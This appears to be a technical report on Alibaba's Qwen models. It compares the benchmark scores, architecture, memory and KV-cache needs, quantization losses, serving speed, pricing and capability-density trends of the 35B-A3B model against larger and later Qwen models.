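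Better data or reinforcement learning may not account for all five points. The April model had to learn to answer both with and without thinking, while Thinking-2507 had to learn only one mode. Alibaba must also have trained the update on longer texts, because its native context limit is eight times as long. Instruct-2507, which doesn't think, matches the April model's score of 138 on Epoch's index. Epoch apparently tested the April model in thinking mode, because its GPQA result matches the one Alibaba reports for that mode. If so, by July the non-thinking version had caught up with the April model's thinking mode.

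### Qwen3-30B-A3B and the 35B model

The 35B model's closest counterpart in the older generation is Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its 2507 version, released on 30 July 2025, has 30.5 billion total and 3.3 billion active parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3 30B A3B 2507 (Reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The 35B model has about 15 per cent more parameters in total and slightly fewer active ones. The older model reads only text, uses ordinary attention in every layer and has half as many experts per layer. Comparing the two therefore measures the combined effect of a new design and new training at nearly the same size.

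The clearest result for this pair is the ten-point gain on Bojie Li's test of obscure facts. On Li's trend, scores rise 16 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, so the small difference in size explains only about one point of the gain. The other nine points are equivalent to having 10^(9/16), or about 3.7, times as many parameters. The same calculation for the dense models Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-27B gives a factor of about 2.5.

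Both results are close to the earlier rough estimate that data and architecture together had the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters by 2.5 to 4.5. Reinforcement learning probably contributed little to these results, because it barely changed Qwen3's knowledge scores. But recall is only one ability, individual models scatter widely around Li's trend, and Li may have tested the April version of Qwen3-30B-A3B instead of the July one.

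### Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 16 April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B*, seven weeks after Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Architecture* shows the same design, with the same mix of layers and number of experts. According to SGLang, Alibaba kept this mix of layers from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8. The two models are therefore the best available evidence of how much training alone can improve Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

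Alibaba Cloud published scores for both models and for Qwen3.5-27B. The table gives a selection.

| Test | What it asks of the model | 35B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Jobs on a computer's command line | 40.5 | 51.5 | 41.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes for real software bugs | 70.0 | 73.4 | 75.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | The same in several programming languages | 60.3 | 67.2 | 69.3 |
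| NL2Repo | A whole software project from a description | 20.5 | 29.4 | 27.3 |
| SkillsBench | Tasks with written guides to follow | 4.4 | 28.7 | 27.2 |
| MCPMark | Work in outside programs and services | 27.0 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| Tool Decathlon | Long tasks with many different tools | 28.7 | 26.9 | 31.5 |
| TAU3-Bench | Customer service under a company's rules | 68.9 | 67.2 | 68.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming-contest problems | 74.6 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
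| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 84.2 | 86.0 | 85.5 |
| HLE | Very hard questions from specialists | 22.4 | 21.4 | 24.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic questions | 85.3 | 85.2 | 86.1 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions in many fields | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.6 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 90.2 | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| ODinW-13 | Finding objects in pictures | 42.6 | 50.8 | 41.1 |
| SimpleVQA | Factual questions about pictures | 58.3 | 58.9 | 56.0 |

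Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored higher than Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in 21 of the 29 language rows, lower in seven and the same in one. It scored higher in nine of the ten rows for coding agents, the use Alibaba promoted it for. It gained little on the four knowledge tests and scored slightly lower on customer service and Tool Decathlon.

The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is probably real. The test has 89 tasks, so an 11-point gain means about ten more tasks solved, and Alibaba averaged five runs. If repeated runs help as much as in Miller's worked example, the standard error of the gap is about 5 points, or less if the same tasks were hard for both models. The SWE-bench Verified result is less conclusive. The gain is 3.4 points, or 4.2 if measured from the score of 69.2 on the 35B model's February card. With 500 tasks and a paired comparison, the standard error would be about 2 points.

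The largest gain, 24 points on SkillsBench, is the most doubtful as a measure of improvement. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored only 4.4, while Qwen3.5-27B, from the same generation, scored 27.2. The two are close on most other tests, so the 35B model may have failed on something specific to SkillsBench, such as the format of its commands. The rating on Alibaba's internal web-design test also rose sharply, from 978 to 1397. By the usual formula for such ratings, the AI judge would prefer the newer model's work about 11 times in 12, but outsiders can't check this because they don't have access to the test.

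Alibaba also gave Qwen3.6 a new option to keep its reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, and recommended the option for agent tasks. If Alibaba used this option in the tests, part of the gain comes from a change in how the model runs. The option can't explain the gains on contest programming, where there are no earlier turns.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B beats the older models on some tests where Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost to them. It leads Thinking-2507 by 5.3 points on LiveCodeBench, where Qwen3.5-35B-A3B trailed by half a point. It also beats both versions of the 235B vision model on ODinW-13, where Qwen3.5-35B-A3B trailed both. Evidently, a model of this size and design could do better on those tests with different training.

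Qwen3.6-35B-A3B still trails the 235B models on some knowledge tests. Thinking-2507 scores higher on MMLU-Redux, C-Eval and SuperGPQA, and the 235B vision model scores higher on SimpleVQA. These results are consistent with recall depending on total parameters. They are also consistent with Alibaba concentrating on agent work and leaving the initial training mostly unchanged, which seems likely because the two 35B models were released only seven weeks apart. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is therefore better evidence of the effect of post-training than of better data, though Alibaba hasn't disclosed whether it trained the model from scratch. Alibaba had already released the larger Qwen3.6-Plus, so it may also have had a better teacher model.

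### The dense Qwen3.5-27B

Qwen3.5-27B, which Alibaba released alongside the 35B model, has the same pattern of Gated DeltaNet and gated attention layers, according to Qwen. It has no experts, so it uses nine times as many parameters for each token as the 35B model. In Alibaba's April table, it scores higher than the 35B model in 24 of 29 language rows and 16 of 22 vision rows.

The differences in that table allow a comparison between the effects of more training and more active parameters. Both columns below give the average change from the 35B model in percentage points. The coding row leaves out SkillsBench, because of the odd 4.4, and the web-design test, which has no percentage score.

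| Kind of test | Number of tests | Later training (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) | More active parameters (Qwen3.5-27B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 8 | +5.3 | +3.4 |
| General agents | 7 | +2.5 | +5.3 |
| Knowledge | 4 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Science, mathematics and contest programming | 8 | +2.1 | +2.9 |
| Vision | 22 | +1.1 | +0.8 |

More active parameters helped on every kind of test, most of all on general agent tasks. Later training helped more than extra active parameters did with coding agents, its apparent target, and with vision, though much of the average vision gain comes from ODinW-13. The dense Qwen3.5-27B beat Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in eight of the ten coding-agent rows but beat Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in only three. Over all 29 language rows, its wins fell from 24 to 17. Alibaba thus made up a large part of the dense model's advantage in seven weeks by retraining the 35B model.

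Artificial Analysis also gives the dense model a higher score on its index, 23 against 19, although both scores are estimates. In its individual tests, the dense model scored 24 per cent against 21 on HLE and 78 against 72 on questions about long documents. The dense model also scored slightly higher on AA-Omniscience, at −44 against −48, but that index penalises wrong answers, so the higher score doesn't prove that the dense model knows more.

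This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of active parameters, because Qwen3.5-27B also has fewer total parameters and Alibaba may have trained it differently. But the smaller total should, if anything, lower its scores. The margins are modest for nine times the computation per token, which helps explain why Alibaba can describe the two models as similar overall.

### Qwen4-35B-A3B

Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on 4 December 2026, has a different design from its predecessor, although both have "35B-A3B" in their names. The table compares it with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The specifications come from PyTorchKR's *Qwen4-35B-A3B 공개* (2026), except for the older model's text limit, which comes from NVIDIA's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*.

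| | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen4-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 40 | 40 |
| Layers with Gated DeltaNet | 30 | 30 |
| The other ten layers | Gated attention over all earlier tokens | Sparse attention over selected tokens |
| Experts used for each token | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared |
| N-gram embeddings | None | 20 billion parameters |
| Native text limit | About 262,000 tokens | About 1,049,000 tokens |

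In each sparse attention layer, a small indexer divides the earlier tokens into groups of four. It scores each group by comparing the current token's query with the average of the group's keys, and selects up to 512 groups. Attention then uses only the tokens in those groups, at most 2,048, plus up to three recent ones that don't yet fill a group. In a text of a million tokens, that is about 0.2 per cent. The indexer still has to score about 260,000 groups, so the work still grows with the text's length, but far more slowly than with full attention.

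Alibaba also widened the path that carries information between layers. In earlier models, each layer adds its result to a single list of numbers for each token and passes that list on. Qwen4-35B-A3B passes on four lists for each token, and learned gates control what each layer reads from them and writes to them.

Alibaba compared Qwen4-35B-A3B on 12 tests with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the much larger preview of the Qwen4 design. It won six and lost six. Its largest loss was 16.1 to 27.1 on FrontierCode-AA 2.0, a coding test. It also beat the dense Qwen3.8-27B on ten of the 12, as 凤凰网 reported. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B* lists a score of 21.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.1, which can't be compared with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's 51.5 because the two models were tested on different versions.

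On Artificial Analysis's index, which is broader than Alibaba's list of tests, Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 24.7 at its highest reasoning effort, clearly behind the larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which scored 28.5. The two models roughly tie on Alibaba's tests. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also compared less well with a larger model on a broader outside index than on Alibaba's tests.

The gain over the 35B model is harder to measure. That model's estimated index score of 19 suggests a gain of about six points in nine months. However, 凤凰网 reports a score of 20 for Qwen3.8-27B, which is lower than the estimate of 23 for the much older Qwen3.5-27B. Alibaba is unlikely to have made its 27B model worse over three updates, so either the estimates for the Qwen3.5 models are too high or the scores come from different versions of the index. If the estimates are too high, the gain is larger than six points.

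### N-gram embeddings and the size in the name

An n-gram is a short run of tokens. Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B*, explains the new lookup table with the phrase "New York City". Suppose that each word is one token and the model has just read "City":

1. The software takes the last two tokens ("York City") and the last three ("New York City").
2. It applies eight hash functions to each run. A hash function is a fixed rule that turns the tokens into a row number.
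3. It fetches the 16 rows, each with 128 learned numbers, and joins them into one list of 2,048.
4. In the second layer, a gate on each of the four paths decides how much of this list to add, and attention then reads a mixture of the four.

The model can thus retrieve information about New York City without first working out that the three separate tokens name a place. It learns the contents of the rows during training, as it does its other parameters.

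The table has 20.5 billion parameters in about 160 million rows. A vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, like the 35B model's, allows about 62 billion pairs and far more triples, so many of them must share rows. Two runs of tokens are very unlikely to get the same result from all eight hash functions, and the gates can suppress a retrieved list that doesn't fit the context.

The idea resembles a mixture of experts taken further, since both add parameters that most tokens don't use. A mixture of experts needs a router to compute which experts to select, but here the tokens themselves determine which rows of the table to use. The software can therefore start fetching rows before the model reaches the second layer, and can keep the table in ordinary memory or on a disk.

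DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, trained a model with such a table, which it calls Engram, then switched the table off to test what it contributes. According to Kellogg, the model lost 56 to 71 per cent of its score on tests of factual recall, but only 7 to 19 per cent on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. It also lost 38 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 64 per cent on the harder MATH.

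These losses measure how much the trained model relied on the table. They overstate the table's net benefit, because a model trained without it would have learned to store some of the same information elsewhere. DeepSeek ran the test on its own model, so the proportions may differ for Qwen4-35B-A3B. Still, the large losses on recall suggest that the table holds much of what ordinary parameters would otherwise have to store.

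The "35B" in the name does not count the table. Qwen's download page lists 57 billion parameters, the sum of 35 billion in the main model, 20 billion in the table and 2 billion in a module that drafts several tokens ahead. At one common 4-bit setting, the model's files take up 35.18 gigabytes, compared with 22.13 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, according to InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here*. The table makes up 11.52 gigabytes of the larger total.

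Alibaba has a reason to count this way, since each token uses only about one ten-millionth of the table. The table therefore adds almost no computation and doesn't have to occupy the graphics processor's memory. The active count is also approximate, since PyTorchKR notes that Hugging Face, which hosts the files, puts it at about 3.8 billion.

A comparison of how much ability fits into a given number of parameters has to include the table, though. With the table included, Qwen4-35B-A3B has about 1.6 times as many parameters as the 35B model, and the 235B model is 4.2 times its size instead of 6.7. If the table stores facts as efficiently as other parameters, Li's trend predicts about three extra points of recall from the added size alone. TechNode reported that Alibaba also changed the training to put more emphasis on long office tasks and on code for websites, 3D models and games. Any gain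 over Qwen3.6-35B-A3B therefore combines the effects of a new design, new training and more parameters, even though both models have "35B" in their names.

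## Memory, speed and price

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (the 35B model) needs about a seventh of the memory and a seventh of the computation per token of the 235B model, and the savings are larger on long texts. Users get only part of this benefit. The 35B model generates about 1.6 times as many tokens as Thinking-2507 on the same tests. Commercial services run it 1.6 to 5 times as fast as Thinking-2507, and its price per token has ranged from about the same to a twentieth as much. "Efficient" can mean using less memory, less computation per token, fewer tokens per answer or less money, and the 35B model is clearly better only on the first two.

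### Memory for the weights

The size of a model's weights in bytes is its total number of parameters times the number of bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 16 bits, the usual precision for published weights, the 35B model needs 70 gigabytes (GB) and the 235B model needs 470 GB. Quantization reduces both sizes in proportion to the number of bits per parameter.

The published sizes below come from Willison, AesSedai's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B GGUF* and LocalAI's *APEX*, a page about a quantization method. The table converts them from binary to decimal gigabytes. A binary gigabyte is 7 per cent larger than a decimal one.

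| Precision | 35B, calculated | 35B, published | 235B, calculated | 235B, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 70 GB | 69 GB | 470 GB | 470 GB |
| 8 bits | 35 GB | 37 GB | 235 GB | 236 GB |
| 4 bits | 17.5 GB | 22 to 23 GB | 117.5 GB | |

The "4-bit" files are about 30 per cent larger than the calculation predicts because their makers keep the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. AesSedai's version averages 5.19 bits per parameter. At that average, the 235B model would take up about 152 GB.

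| Hardware | Memory | 35B model | 235B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming graphics card | 16 GB | About 3 bits, or 4 bits with some experts in main memory | No |
| Home computer | 32 GB | 4 bits | No |
| One NVIDIA H100 | 80 GB | 16 bits, with about 10 GB to spare | No |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark, a small desktop machine | 122 GB | 16 bits | About 3 bits |
| Four H100s | 320 GB | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | 16 bits | 16 bits |

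LM Studio, a program for running models at home, lists a minimum of 21 GB of system memory for the 35B model. Many laptops and desktops have that much, but the 235B model needs a specialised machine even at low precision.

Some published estimates for the 235B model are much lower. Willison quotes a VentureBeat estimate that the 16-bit version of Instruct-2507 needs 88 GB of graphics memory. That is less than a fifth of the size of the weights, so the model could run only if most of the experts stayed in slower memory.

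### How much accuracy quantization costs

AesSedai measured how much each version of the 35B model differs from the original. The table gives the change in perplexity and the KL divergence, which would be zero if a version gave every possible next token the same probability as the original does.

| Bits per parameter | Size | Change in perplexity | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.51 | 37.8 GB | +0.03% | 0.005 |
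| 6.12 | 27.1 GB | +0.01% | 0.006 |
| 5.19 | 23.0 GB | +0.41% | 0.010 |
| 4.17 | 18.5 GB | +1.56% | 0.024 |
| 3.26 | 14.5 GB | +5.92% | 0.062 |

The loss of quality is negligible down to about 5 bits and rises quickly below 4. LocalAI found the same pattern. Its smallest version is 13 GB and has a perplexity 8.4 per cent higher than the original's. LocalAI saves most of the space on the routed experts, because each token uses only a few of them. It keeps the shared expert at 8 bits, because coarse rounding would destroy some unusually large values there.

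In *Summary of Qwen3.5 GGUF Evaluations + My Evaluation Method*, Marie (2026) tested quantized Qwen3.5 models on between 750 and 998 questions about programming, science, mathematics and general knowledge, because perplexity doesn't show how many more mistakes a user will see. Marie measured the relative increase in errors, so a fall from 90 to 85 right answers in 100 is a 50 per cent increase, and treated changes of up to 10 per cent as noise. For the 35B, 27B and 9B models, Marie concluded that 4 bits is "very safe", that 3 bits is not always good enough, and that users should avoid 2 bits. Accuracy on easy mathematics held up even at 2 bits, but knowledge and harder reasoning got worse. The 35B model already knows slightly less than Thinking-2507, and heavy quantization would add to that weakness.

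The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B stayed accurate in a 2-bit version. If the 235B model tolerates compression equally well, users could compress it further than the 35B model. LocalAI's table includes a 2-bit version of the 35B model that averages about 2.8 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 235B model would take up 82 GB, only 3.6 times as much as the 35B model at 5.19 bits. However, Marie didn't test the 235B model, which belongs to an older generation with a different design.

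The effect of lower precision on agent work is harder to assess. Schwartz (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantized LLMs for Local Coding Agents Part 3*, ran four versions of the 35B model on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The 5-bit version fixed 38.8 per cent of them, the 8-bit version 40.4 per cent and a 16-bit version 36.2 per cent. The original weights, running on different software, fixed 46.0 per cent. Lower precision is unlikely to be the reason the quantized versions beat the 16-bit one. The 16-bit version ran out of time on 275 tasks, compared with 8 and 11 for the quantized versions, and Schwartz suspected that running too many agents at once had caused the timeouts.

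All four scores are far below the 69.2 per cent that Alibaba reports. The timeouts and the agent software, which passes the model's commands to the computer, may each explain part of the gap. Schwartz used OpenHands, a public package, and could not find a detailed description of Alibaba's set-up. The experiment gives no reason to avoid the 5-bit version, but people who run the model at home shouldn't assume they will match Alibaba's score.

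### Memory for long texts

A model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token in the key-value cache, which takes up

bytes per token = 2 × layers × heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 is for keys and values, "layers" means only those with ordinary attention, and "heads" means only the key-value heads. The 35B model's card, which arvvvvvv reproduces in *axelle*, lists ten such layers with two heads of size 256. For the 235B model, Qwen lists 94 layers with four heads but omits the head size. ApX, a site that collects specifications, gives it as 128. That is consistent with the model's parameter count, since halving or doubling the head size would give far too few or too many parameters outside the experts.

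| | 35B | 235B |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, at 16 bits | 2 × 10 × 2 × 256 × 2 | 2 × 94 × 4 × 128 × 2 |
| Cache per token | 20,480 bytes | 192,512 bytes |
| Cache for 262,144 tokens | 5.4 GB | 50.5 GB |

The 235B model's cache is 9.4 times as large as the 35B model's. Each layer with ordinary attention stores the same amount in both models, because two heads of size 256 hold as many numbers as four of size 128. The difference comes from the number of these layers, which is 94 in the 235B model and 10 in the 35B model. The 35B model has only 40 layers in total, which accounts for a factor of 2.35, and 30 of them use linear attention, which accounts for the remaining factor of 4.

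The 30 linear layers also need a fixed amount of memory. Each has 32 matrices of 128 by 128 numbers. Across all 30 layers, that is 15.7 million numbers, or 31 megabytes at 16 bits. The cache reaches that size after about 1,500 tokens.

These savings matter in normal use because both models write long chains of reasoning. Qwen advises users to leave room for about 128,000 tokens with either model. That many tokens take up about 2.7 GB of memory with the 35B model and 25 GB with the 235B model. With 4-bit weights and a text of the maximum length, the 35B model needs about 28 GB in total and the 235B model about 203 GB.

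A company that serves many users needs a separate cache for each conversation. One 80 GB processor holding the 35B model at 8 bits has room for about eight full-length conversations. Four such processors holding the 235B model at 8 bits have room for one. The smaller model can therefore serve about 32 times as many full-length conversations per processor. Most conversations are much shorter, and the advantage is smaller for them.

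### Computation per token

The figures of 6 and 44 billion operations per token leave out the work of consulting earlier text. For each earlier token, an attention head does about two operations per number in the key to compare it with the query, and two per number in the value to add it to the result. The extra work for one new token is therefore

operations = 4 × layers × query heads × head size × earlier tokens

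The 35B model has 16 query heads per layer and does about 164,000 extra operations for each earlier token, compared with 64 query heads per layer and about 3.1 million operations for the 235B model.

| Earlier tokens | 35B, billion operations | 235B, billion operations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 44 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 7.6 | 75 | 10 |
| 262,144 | 49 | 851 | 17 |

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B needs a seventh of the computation that Qwen3-235B-A22B needs for short questions. For the longest texts, it needs less than a fourteenth, because attention accounts for most of the computation in both models at that length.

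### Speed on commercial services

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis measured 150 tokens per second for the 35B model and 93 for Thinking-2507, with inputs of 10,000 tokens. The 35B model was only 1.6 times as fast, although it did a tenth of the computation per token.

The two figures come from different companies' services. Artificial Analysis uses the developer's own service if there is one and otherwise the median across hosts, so it measured the 35B model on Alibaba's service and Thinking-2507 on the one host that still offered it. The comparison is fairer in April, when Alibaba hosted both. Dataconomy's page then listed two speeds for each model in different places, 37 and 44 tokens per second for Thinking-2507 and 150 and 181 for the 35B model. By those figures, the 35B model was 3.4 to 4.9 times as fast, still well short of tenfold.

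As LocalAI explains, a processor generating text for one user spends most of its time reading the active parameters from memory, so arithmetic rarely limits speed. At 16 bits, the processor reads 6 GB per token for the 35B model and 44 GB for the 235B model. The 35B model should therefore still be about seven times as fast on identical hardware.

Hosts don't run the two models on identical hardware, however. The 235B model is too large for one processor, so a host has to divide it among several, which read their shares at the same time. Qwen's example commands for the 8-bit Thinking-2507 use four. If a host ran the 35B model on one processor and the 235B model on four, the smaller model's sevenfold speed advantage for each user would shrink to less than twofold, before counting the time the four processors spend exchanging results. The larger model would still occupy four times as much hardware.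 Hosts rarely publish such details, so this is only an example of how the gap could narrow.

A host also chooses how many users share a processor. Each reading of the weights can serve many conversations at once, which lowers the cost per token but slows each conversation. In Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, the 35B model's speed ranges from 67 tokens per second at SiliconFlow to 158 at DeepInfra, a factor of 2.3, which is more than the October gap between the two models.

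Alibaba also hosts the dense Qwen3.5-27B, which makes it a useful comparison. The 27B model uses nine times as many parameters per token as the 35B model, but Artificial Analysis found the 35B model only about twice as fast, at 149 tokens per second versus 75.

Total output per processor matters more to a host than speed per user, and the new design has a larger advantage in total output. According to SemiAnalysis, Alibaba reports that Qwen3.5-397B-A17B generates 3.5 times as many tokens per second as the 235B model with 32,000 tokens of context and 7.2 times as many with 256,000. It has only slightly fewer active parameters than the 235B model (17 billion against 22 billion), so most of the gain must have another cause. By the formula above, its cache is 6.3 times smaller, which would explain why the advantage grows with context length. The 35B model has an even smaller cache and far fewer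 active parameters, so it should gain more.

### Speed on home hardware

On a DGX Spark, LocalAI measured the following speeds for versions of the 35B model.

| Version | Size | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 69 GB | 30.4 |
| 8 bits | 37 GB | 52.5 |
| 4 bits, from the company Unsloth | 22 GB | 58.1 |
| LocalAI's smallest | 13 GB | 74.4 |

Quantization makes the model faster because the processor has less to read. But the largest file is 5.3 times the size of the smallest, and the smallest version runs only 2.4 times as fast. If time per token rises linearly with file size, these two versions imply that about 9 of the 33 milliseconds per token at 16 bits don't depend on file size. Fixed time like this also reduces the speed gained from having fewer active parameters.

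Hacker News user Maxious reported that a 4-bit version ran at 63 tokens per second with a 200,000-token context on a gaming graphics card with 16 GB of memory. The file is larger than the card's memory, so part of the model must have been in the computer's main memory. Splitting a mixture-of-experts model this way works reasonably well because processing each token uses only a few of the experts stored in main memory.

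The 235B model would not fit on either machine at the same precision. On a larger machine with equally fast memory, it should run at about a seventh of the 35B model's speed, or roughly 8 tokens per second. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 21 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for the 35B model.

### Tokens per answer

A small model can lose its advantage in speed and price by generating more tokens. On version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's index, the 35B model used 100 million output tokens and Thinking-2507 used 63 million. Thinking-2507 used 87 million on a recent version of the index, but the company has no count for the 35B model there.

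The 235B model does 7.3 times as much computation per token as the 35B model, but the 35B model's answers were 1.6 times as long. Over the whole set of tests, the 235B model therefore did about 4.6 times as much computation (7.3/1.6). The true ratio is probably somewhat larger, because this estimate leaves out the computation used for attention to earlier text.

Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) uses a similar measure, a "compute proxy", to account for both active parameters and tokens written. The table applies the calculation above to several models and adds the cost of the output at Alibaba's prices. The 122B model's token and price figures come from Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 122B A10B (Reasoning)*.

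| Model | Index 4.0 | Output tokens | Operations | Cost of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking-2507 | 29.5 | 63 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | $529 |
| 35B | 37 | 100 million | 0.6 × 10¹⁸ | $200 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 42 | 91 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | $291 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42 | 98 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁸ | $235 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, thinking off | 37 | 25 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | $60 |

With thinking off, the dense Qwen3.5-27B matched the 35B model's score with a quarter of the tokens. It needed more than twice the computation. But its output cost less than a third as much, if Alibaba charges the same price with thinking off, and it would finish in about half the time at the speeds Artificial Analysis measured. A customer who pays by the token may do better with a model that uses more computation per token but writes fewer tokens.

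The 35B model compares better with Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a similar model with about 4 billion active parameters. Gemma wrote 73 million tokens, needed about the same total computation as the 35B model, and scored six points lower.

Long reasoning also makes users wait. Artificial Analysis found that the 35B model on Alibaba's service took 15.6 seconds to begin its visible answer with thinking on, and 3.6 seconds with thinking off.

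### Price

Prices for the 35B model and Thinking-2507 vary more between services than between the models. All prices below are in dollars per million tokens.

| Model and service | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking-2507, Alibaba, July 2025 and April 2026 | 0.70 | 8.40 |
| Thinking-2507, last remaining host, October 2026 | 0.23 | 2.30 |
| 35B, Alibaba | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash, Alibaba, at launch | 0.10 | 0.40 |
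| 35B, Doubleword, urgent requests | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 35B, Doubleword, requests that can wait | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Alibaba | 0.30 | 2.40 |

Nine months after Thinking-2507 launched, Alibaba was still charging the launch price that VentureBeat had reported. By then, Alibaba's output price for the 35B model was about a quarter of its output price for Thinking-2507. In October, Artificial Analysis listed both models at the same blended price of $0.42. The blend is seven parts input that the host has already processed and stored, two parts new input and one part output. The prices match because the Thinking-2507 figure comes from a cheaper outside host and the 35B model's comes from Alibaba. On DeepInfra, the 35B model's blended price was $0.16.

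Alibaba sold essentially the same model at two prices. The Decoder reported that Qwen3.5-Flash cost $0.40 per million output tokens at launch, a fifth of what Alibaba charges for output from the model sold as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Flash also includes extra tools and accepts longer inputs, so computing costs can't explain its lower price. Alibaba may want to steer customers towards Flash, but it hasn't given a reason.

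Even where price reflects cost, the cost depends mostly on how fully a host uses its processors. Marie rents a processor with 96 GB of graphics memory, enough for the 35B model at 16 bits, for $1.49 an hour. If it generated 150 tokens per second for a single user, it would produce 540,000 tokens an hour at $2.76 per million, more than Alibaba charges. With ten users at the same speed, the cost would fall to 28 cents per million, though in practice each user's speed would drop somewhat. A host can keep its processors busy more easily with a popular model than with an old one that has few customers. Doubleword charges a tenth as much for output when the customer can wait, presumably because it can run such requests when its processors would otherwise be idle.

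The same reasoning explains why output costs eight times as much as input on Alibaba's service, even though input and output tokens each need about the same amount of arithmetic. The model can read its weights once to process many input tokens together, but it has to generate output one step at a time.

The 35B model's longer answers also add to its cost. At the October prices, generating the output for version 4.0 of the index would cost $145 with Thinking-2507 and $200 with the 35B model on Alibaba's service. At the launch price of Flash, the same output would cost $40.

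## How fast open models are getting smaller for the same ability

If the 35B model and Thinking-2507 are equally capable, Alibaba halved the parameters needed for that level of ability about every two and a half months. That is slightly faster than the "densing law", a 2024 estimate that the best open models halve in size for the same ability about every three months. But a pair of models picked by their developer is weak evidence of a trend, and the rate depends heavily on the test. Factual recall, for example, has improved far more slowly across open models. On Epoch AI's index, small open models have taken about a year to match the leading closed ones.

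### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, set out to measure ability per parameter. Dividing a test score by the number of parameters would be misleading, because a model twice as large doesn't get twice as many answers right. They instead calculated how large a standard reference model would have to be to get the same score (its effective size), and defined

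capability density = effective size / actual size

MiniCPM-3-4B, for example, has 4 billion parameters and a density of about 3, so it performs like a reference model with about 12 billion.

The calculation has three steps:

1. The team trained six reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, on varying amounts of text. They fitted the usual scaling law, without its constant term, to the loss on worked answers to the test questions: *L* = *a*/*N*^*α* + *b*/*D*^*β*.
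2. They fitted an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a test score. This step also used larger finished models, because the six small ones score little better than random guessing.
3. For any other model, they worked back from its score to a loss, and from the loss to the size a reference model would need if trained on 1 trillion tokens.

They applied this to 29 open base models, using five tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The natural logarithm of density rose by 0.0073 a day along a line through the highest densities at each date. Density therefore doubled every ln 2 / 0.0073 = 95 days, which is about a 14-fold increase a year.

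Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that contamination may have inflated some scores, and they left out post-training, which probably accounts for much of the 35B model's improvement. The method also can't assign an effective size to very strong models. If a model's loss is below *b*/*D*^*β*, no reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens could match it, however large. Some of the team work at ModelBest, the company behind MiniCPM, so they have an interest in a measure on which small models do well.

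### The halving time for this pair

The 35B model came out 7.0 months after Thinking-2507. If the two are level, the halving time is

7.0 / log₂(235/35) = 7.0 / 2.75 = 2.6 months

Over the same period, the densing law predicts a 4.8-fold cut in size, compared with the actual 6.7-fold cut.

However, a small difference in ability changes the halving time a great deal. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scores 3.2 points higher than the 35B model and has 11 times as many parameters. At that rate, one index point corresponds to about a doubling in size. In the same data, the 35B model is 0.8 points behind Thinking-2507, which raises the halving time to 3.8 months. In the current index, it is one point ahead, which lowers the halving time to 1.8 months. Both models' scores are uncertain by several points, so the true halving time could be well outside this range.

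For factual recall, Li's trend of 16 points per tenfold increase in size gives a similar conversion. The table uses the same trend for the other two recall tests, but it is only a rough guess that the trend holds for them.

| Test | 35B model against the older model | Equivalent cut in size | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, if level | Level | 6.7 times | 2.6 months |
| Epoch's index, September 2026 | 0.8 points behind | 3.7 times | 3.8 months |
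| AA-Omniscience | 2 points behind | 5.0 times | 3.0 months |
| Li's obscure facts | Level, probably with the April 2025 version | 6.7 times | 3.6 months |
| SimpleQA Verified | 20 points behind | None | None |

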